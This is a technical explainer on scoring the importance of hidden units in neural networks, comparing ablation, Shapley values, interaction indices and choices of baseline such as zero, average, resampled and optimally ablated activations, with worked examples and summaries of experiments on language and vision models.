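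Both definitions are in current use. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) identifies the key neurons of an image classifier as those whose individual removal lowers accuracy the most. By that standard, neither unit 1 nor unit 2 is a key neuron, although the network would get 80% of its answers wrong if both were removed. Vahedifar and colleagues instead divide a network's performance among its neurons by Shapley value, which would rank these two units highest.

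This problem affects pruning methods because they remove many units at once. In *FAIR-Pruner*, Lin, Hussien and colleagues (2025) prove that the increase in loss from removing a group of units is at most the sum of the single-removal scores plus a term for interactions. In the accuracy example, the single-removal scores for units 1 and 2 add up to 0, so the entire 0.8 drop in accuracy comes from interactions.

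Their method, developed for deep networks, uses single-removal scores only to protect units. It selects candidates for removal with a separate ranking, based in the image models on how differently a unit responds to different classes. In each layer, it removes as many units as it can while keeping the overlap between the candidates and the most sensitive units below a set tolerance. Lin and colleagues found that single-removal scores, which they estimate from gradients, pick out a few very influential units but hardly distinguish among the rest. Spare capacity would produce that pattern, but they attribute it to limited data, noisy gradients and the many units whose individual effects are small.

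### Measuring the interaction itself

Instead of choosing between two scores that treat overlap differently, one can report the overlap separately. For units i and j and a set T of other active units, the interaction is

δ_ij(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

The Shapley interaction index averages this over all the sets T that leave out both units:

I_ij = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × δ_ij(T).

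A negative index means that the units tend to duplicate each other, and a positive one means that they tend to need each other. In *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, Roubens and Grabisch (1999) derived the index from axioms like those for the Shapley value. One of these axioms gives the index a simple interpretation. I_ij is unit i's Shapley value when unit j is always on, minus its Shapley value when unit j is always off.

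In the accuracy example, I_12 is −0.8 and the other two indices are zero. For squared error at a least-squares fit, δ_ij(T) is −2E[c_i c_j] whatever T is, so the overlapping pair has an index of −1.8. In both cases,

φ_j = ablation score − ½ Σ_(i ≠ j) I_ij.

The equation holds whenever no interaction involves three or more units, and it accounts for both reversals. Ablation gives none of the shared effect to either unit, while the Shapley value gives half to each.

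For the example network's probability at (2, 1), a third unit can change the sign of a pair's interaction:

| Pair | Interaction, third unit off | Interaction, third unit on | Shapley interaction index | Shapley–Taylor index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −0.567 | 0.202 | −0.183 | −0.311 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.202 | 0.567 | 0.183 | 0.055 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.361 | 0.408 | 0.023 | −0.105 |

Every pair interacts negatively when the third unit is off and positively when it is on. Methods that test pairs only in the full network therefore measure only the positive interaction. *Hedonic Neurons* (2025) estimates the effect of removing two neurons from a language model together, minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone, and treats positive values as synergy and negative ones as redundancy. By that test, all three pairs here are synergistic, but averaging over both cases makes units 1 and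 2 partly redundant.

The last column comes from *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019). They object that Shapley interaction indices don't add up to anything useful, and that they can exaggerate interactions or have what looks like the wrong sign. Their alternative gives each unit the effect it has when it is the only one on, here 0.684, 0.612 and −0.251. It gives each pair its interaction, measured with whichever units precede both of them in a random order switched on. The six numbers add up to 0.684, the full rise in the probability, but a unit's own score is no longer its Shapley value.

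The two indices disagree about the sign for units 2 and 3 because the Shapley–Taylor index gives twice as much weight to the case where the remaining unit is off as to the case where it is on. The interaction is negative in one case and positive in the other, so neither sign is a mistake. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) recommends treating the Shapley interaction index as extra information alongside the Shapley values, not as a share of the total, and that works best here. With more than a few units, there are too many values of δ_ij(T) to list, but their range is worth reporting next to the average.

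### Which measure for which question

| Question | What to measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| How did the units combine to produce this output? | The logit, or a difference between two logits | Output term |
| Would this answer change without the unit? | The answer | Ablation |
| Can the network do without this unit? | Accuracy or loss over a dataset | Ablation, with the other weights refitted if retraining will follow |
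| Can it do without all of these units? | The same | Ablation of the whole group at once |
| How much of the network's accuracy is due to each unit? | Accuracy | Shapley value |
| Which units raised the probability as the input moved away from a reference? | The probability | Conductance |
| Do two units duplicate each other? | Whichever quantity matters | Interaction, in the full network and on average |

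For a single input and a yes-or-no output, the first row is often enough. The output terms rank the hidden units in the same signed order as ablation or Shapley values would for the probability, the loss or the answer, apart from ties. When "no" is the correct answer, the order for the loss is reversed. The other scores are worth computing when the sizes matter, when there are several possible answers, or when the question is about a whole dataset.

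## How the baseline changes the ranking

On a single input, ablation and the Shapley value both rank hidden units by how far each unit's output term has moved from its baseline value. This holds whether one measures the logit, the probability or the answer. The choice of baseline therefore affects the ranking more than the choice between the two methods. Changing the baseline can reorder the units even on the logit, where all four scores agree.

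Suppose the example network's data consist of the inputs (2, 1), (2, −0.5), (2, −1), (2, −2) and (1, −1). The network's three units then have average activations of 1.8, 0.2 and 0.5. The table splits the logit at (2, 1), which is 3, among the units using v_j × (h_j(x) − h′_j) with three different baselines.

| Baseline | Baseline activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
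| Zero | 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Reference input (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| Average activations | 1.8, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.4 | −2.25 | 0.55 |

Unit 1 has the largest score against zero, but the smallest in absolute value against the other two baselines. Its activation of 2 is high, but is just as high on four of the five inputs, so it explains little about why this logit differs from the average. All three rows are correct, but they divide different totals because the baseline logits are −1, 1 and 2.45.

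No input produces the three average activations together. Units 1 and 2 have activations of 1.8 and 0.2 only at the input (1.8, 0.2), where unit 3's activation is 1 rather than its average of 0.5. Conductance needs a baseline input, so it is undefined for the last row, but the other three methods still agree there.

### Zero

The argument for a zero baseline is that an inactive ReLU unit outputs zero. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues argue in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) that a ReLU network encodes an input in a small set of active units, so an activation of zero means that a feature is missing. They prove that an inactive unit has a Shapley value of zero if the baseline is zero. Replacing the baseline with the unit's actual activation then has no effect, regardless of the other units' activations, because both values are zero. The unit's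 output term and ablation score are zero for the same reason.

Removing some neurons from a deep network can activate others that were inactive. Khakzar and colleagues used this result to criticise methods that search for a small set of neurons able to reproduce a deep network's response to an image. They wrote a pruning algorithm that deliberately exploits the effect and applied it to the image classifier VGG-16. When the algorithm kept 10% of the neurons, about 69% of those it kept had been inactive on the original image. In a network with one hidden layer, removing a unit never activates another.

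It may make sense to give an inactive unit a nonzero score, though. At the input (2, −1), units 2 and 3 are both inactive and the logit is again 3. With a baseline of zero, the three units score 4, 0 and 0. With the average activations as the baseline, they score 0.4, −0.6 and 0.75, so unit 3 ranks first even though it is inactive. This is because unit 3 lowers the logit by 0.75 on average over the five inputs but doesn't lower it here. Ranking it first is reasonable when explaining why the logit is above average, but strange when explaining what produced the logit.

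*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which studies language models, argues that zero is an arbitrary value and that there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component. This objection is weaker for a ReLU unit, which outputs zero whenever it is inactive.

### The average activation

The reason to use a unit's average activation as the baseline is that constant units then score zero. The earlier unit with an activation of 1 on every input and an output weight of 2 only adds a constant to the output, as the output bias does, yet it scores 2 on every input when the baseline is zero.

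*Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) applies this reasoning to pruning. Searching for units that are usually at zero misses those stuck at another value, which can also be removed without changing the network's output by adjusting the next layer's bias. The paper's "mean replacement penalty" is the change in loss from replacing a unit's activation with its average.

The drawback of the average is that the signed logit scores are useless for ranking units over a dataset. Since

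E[v_j × (h_j − E[h_j])] = 0,

every unit's scores average to exactly zero over the data that supplied the baseline. On the five inputs above, for example, unit 1 scores 0.4 four times and −1.6 once.

A dataset ranking therefore needs a measure in which positive and negative scores don't cancel, such as the average absolute score, the variance of the output term, or the increase in a loss. The average absolute scores of the three units are 0.64, 0.96 and 0.90, and the variances are 0.64, 1.44 and 1.35. Both measures rank unit 2 first and unit 1 last. With a zero baseline, the average output terms are 3.6, 0.6 and −0.75, which puts unit 1 far ahead.

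### A chosen input or a random one

A reference input suits someone who wants to know why the network gave this output rather than the one it gave in another case. For example, an applicant refused by a bank might want a comparison with a similar applicant the bank accepted. Language model researchers often compare two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the singular and plural sentences Arora and colleagues used.

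The scores then depend heavily on which reference case one picks. If the reference is (2, −1), the scores at (2, 1) are 0, 3 and −3. They sum to zero because the logit is 3 at both inputs. Unit 1 scores 0 because its activation is the same at both, although removing it would lower both logits to −1. These scores describe a difference between two inputs, so they don't measure what the network needs to produce either output.

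Resampling avoids having to pick one case. It replaces the unit's activation with its activation on an input drawn at random from the data, repeats this many times, and averages the results. On the logit, this is the same as using the average activation, since

E[v_j × (h_j(x) − h_j(X′))] = v_j × (h_j(x) − E[h_j]),

where X′ is the random input. On a probability or a loss, the two can differ, because the average of a curved function isn't the function of the average.

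### The same unit written differently

Another argument against a zero baseline is that setting a unit to zero can have different effects in networks that compute the same function. Replacing a sigmoid unit with its mirror image leaves every output unchanged, but setting the mirror image to zero has the same effect on the logit as setting the original unit to 1.

Replacing a sigmoid with a hyperbolic tangent has a similar effect, because tanh(z/2) = 2σ(z) − 1. The table shows one unit written in three ways, with the output bias adjusted each time to keep the function the same.

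| Version | Output weight | Activation | Average activation | Score against zero | Score against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Mirror image | −2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If another unit has a term of 0.5, this unit ranks above it in two versions and below it in the third.

Adding a constant k to a unit's activation on every input and subtracting v_j k from the output bias doesn't change the network's output. The unit's output term changes by v_j k, but the difference h_j(x) − h′_j stays the same if the baseline is an average or comes from a reference input, because both activations include k. With such a baseline, ablation scores for the probability, the loss or the accuracy also stay the same, since the logit after the replacement doesn't depend on k.

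This is a strong reason not to use a zero baseline with sigmoid units. The reason is weaker for ReLU units, because a ReLU plus a constant is no longer a ReLU, and rescaling a ReLU unit does not move its zero. Some ReLU networks can be rewritten using mirror images of their units, which can change the zero-baseline scores, but it can also change the scores against an average or a reference input.

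### The constant that does the least damage

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) propose replacing a component's value with the constant that keeps the model's outputs closest, on average over a dataset, to its original outputs. They call this method optimal ablation.

They reason that a replacement deletes what the component indicated about the input and can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs with different correct labels, and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is missing, the sensible output is a probability of 0.5 for each label, and the loss of 0.69 measures what the component was contributing. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier assigns probability 1 to the wrong label, and the loss is infinite and no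 longer measures that contribution.

If a replacement doesn't depend on the current input, its average loss can't be lower than the best constant's. A random replacement's loss is an average of the losses from the constants it might take, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Zero, the average activation and resampling are all independent of the current input, so any loss they add beyond the best constant's must come from spoofing.

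#### The best constant for squared error

In a network with one hidden layer and one output, holding unit j at a constant a is equivalent to deleting the unit and adding v_j a to the output bias. Optimal ablation is therefore the same as deleting the unit and refitting the output bias alone.

For squared error, the best constant has a simple form. Let r be the residual, the target minus the output. Replacing h_j with a adds v_j(h_j − a) to the residual, so the mean squared error becomes

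E[r²] + 2v_j E[r(h_j − a)] + v_j² E[(h_j − a)²].

If training has found the least-squares output bias, E[r] = 0. If it has also found the least-squares output weights, E[r h_j] = 0. The middle term then vanishes, and the increase in error is

v_j² E[(h_j − a)²] = v_j² Var(h_j) + v_j² (E[h_j] − a)².

The mean squared change in the output from replacing unit j's activation h_j with a constant a is v_j² Var(h_j) + v_j²(E[h_j] − a)², where v_j is the unit's output weight. The second term is zero when a is the average activation, so the average is the constant that changes the output least. The mean squared change is then v_j² Var(h_j), the variance of the unit's output term c_j = v_j h_j. Replacing the activation with zero gives E[c_j²], which is that variance plus the square of the mean of c_j. Resampling the activation gives exactly twice the variance, because two independent draws from the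 same distribution have a mean squared difference of 2 Var(h_j). Resampling therefore ranks the units in the same order as the average does.

The next table uses the five inputs from the start of the section, with the network's own logits as the targets. The last column gives the results after refitting the output bias and both remaining output weights.

| Hidden unit | Replaced with zero | Replaced with average | Output layer refitted |
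|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.60 | 0.64 | 0.533 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.44 | 0.084 |
| 3 | 1.91 | 1.35 | 0.075 |

The ranking of the units is different in each of the three columns. Unit 1 ranks first when units are zeroed because it mostly acts as a bias, and last when they are replaced by their averages, because its average preserves that bias. After refitting, unit 1 ranks first again because units 2 and 3 are both most active at (2, 1), so each can largely replace the other.

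*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) gives more general conditions. The average activation is the best constant, and the variance gives the right ranking, if the loss has the same curvature and zero gradient with respect to the unit on every example. If the gradient is zero only on average, the average activation is still the best constant, but the variance ranking needs a correction unless the gradient is uncorrelated with the activation. In the derivation above, the fitted bias makes the average gradient zero and the fitted output weight removes the correlation.

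#### When the average is a bad choice

When the output is a probability, replacing a unit's term with its average can do more damage than replacing it with zero. Suppose a network has one hidden unit and no output bias, and the unit's term is 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest. Let the loss be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the new prediction. Replacing the term with its average of 1 gives a mean loss of 0.139, because it raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.73 on most inputs. Replacing it with zero gives a mean loss of only 0.069. The best constant is about 0.2, which gives a mean loss of 0.064.

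Li and Janson compared replacement methods on 156 components of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The components were attention heads, which move information between words, and feed-forward blocks. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under average replacement, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 11.1% of the loss under zeroing.

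Counterfactual replacement, which substitutes activations from the same sentence with different names, gives another ranking of the components. Optimal ablation's ranking had a correlation of 0.907 with this one, compared with 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. Zero ablation therefore agreed least with the counterfactual ranking, though that ranking isn't a ground truth.

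Optimal ablation is a good way to measure how well a model could do without a component. But like any method that removes one unit at a time, it gives each of two interchangeable units a score near zero. It also provides no special baseline for explaining a single input, because the best constant to replace a unit with depends on the dataset and the loss.

### Experiments on replacement values

All the recent experiments below use deeper networks, where a replacement value passes through further non-linear layers.

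The evidence closest to the shallow case comes from vision transformers for image classification, which contain many blocks with one hidden layer each. In *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025) pruned one such model, DeiT-Base, by removing the half of its hidden neurons whose activations varied least. When they added the removed neurons' average effect to the next layer's bias, accuracy fell from 81.73% to 66.40%. When they left it out, which amounts to zeroing the neurons, accuracy fell to 26.04%. After ten more epochs of training, the two versions reached 80.99% and 80.62%, so the replacement value mattered much less after retraining.

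Berisha and colleagues call activation variance the optimal criterion for this kind of pruning. It is optimal for reconstructing the activations, but the output error also depends on the output weights, which enter the derivation through the factor v_j². A neuron that varies little can still have a large effect on the output if its output weight is large.

#### Language models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of replacing neuron activations in the language model Qwen2.5-32B. For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of neurons, replaced their activations, and measured accuracy on other tasks of the same kind. One method used counterfactual activations, which came from a slightly altered prompt with a different correct answer.

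| Kind of task | Drop with counterfactual | Drop with average | Drop with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The drops are in percentage points. Replacing activations with zero did more damage than replacing them with their average on language and physical reasoning, and less on the other two kinds of task. The largest drop was in formal reasoning with the average and in language with zero. Counterfactual activations did by far the most damage, which Han and colleagues expected because those activations push the model towards a wrong answer. In Li and Janson's terms, much of that damage is spoofing. Han and colleagues may also have increased the damage by choosing the neurons with a score that used the same counterfactual baseline.

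Their main conclusion, that removing a task's neurons hurts tasks of the same kind more than other tasks, held with all three replacements. *Beyond Importance* (2026) similarly found that, among 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small, the same group ranked first for recalling facts whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value from another prompt, though the sizes of the effects changed.

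Further down a ranking, the choice of baseline can matter more. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to find "backup" attention heads, which compensate when other heads fail, in GPT-2 small. It scored each ranking by the area under a curve, which is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Ranking heads by removing them one at a time scored 0.603 when the removed head's output was replaced with zero, 0.691 with a resampled output, 0.699 with random noise of the same average and spread, and 0.753 with the average output. The paper's own ranking, which accounts for what else has been removed, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four replacements. For finding backups, interactions between heads mattered much more than the replacement value.

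Some researchers prefer a baseline of zero for practical reasons. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, notes that zeroing a head removes both its average output and its variation, while replacing its output with the average removes only the variation. These two parts correspond to the squared average and the variance in the derivation above. In preliminary tests, average replacement often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so the main experiments used zero. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), which studied neurons in models that score other language models' answers, also used zero and found that average replacement gave more variable results.

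However, steadier or larger effects aren't necessarily more accurate. For example, zeroing a head that mostly supplies a constant will have a large and very repeatable effect.

A score can also look worse than it is when its baseline differs from the one used in its test. Arora and colleagues report a benchmark of connections between large components of Llama 3.1. In it, the plain gradient estimate had an error of 0.08 when it used the same counterfactual baseline as the test, and 0.15 when it used average activations. Their main findings about individual neurons still held when they replaced the neurons outside the selected group with zero instead of the average.

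In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence on ranking individual neurons. Their method learns an ordering of a model's components by training it to preserve the model's behaviour when only the top few remain intact. They checked the orderings against neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that earlier work had linked to arithmetic tasks, including questions about months. When the other neurons' activations were replaced with counterfactual values, the method ranked the known neurons very highly under suitable training settings. When they were replaced with zero, the share of known neurons recovered was "significantly noisier from task to task". For example, on the months task, one training algorithm recovered many of them and another didn't.

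Several gradient-based scores did well with counterfactual replacements but much worse with zero, while the learned ordering did well with both. A benchmark that uses only one replacement value may therefore favour scores that do well with that value.
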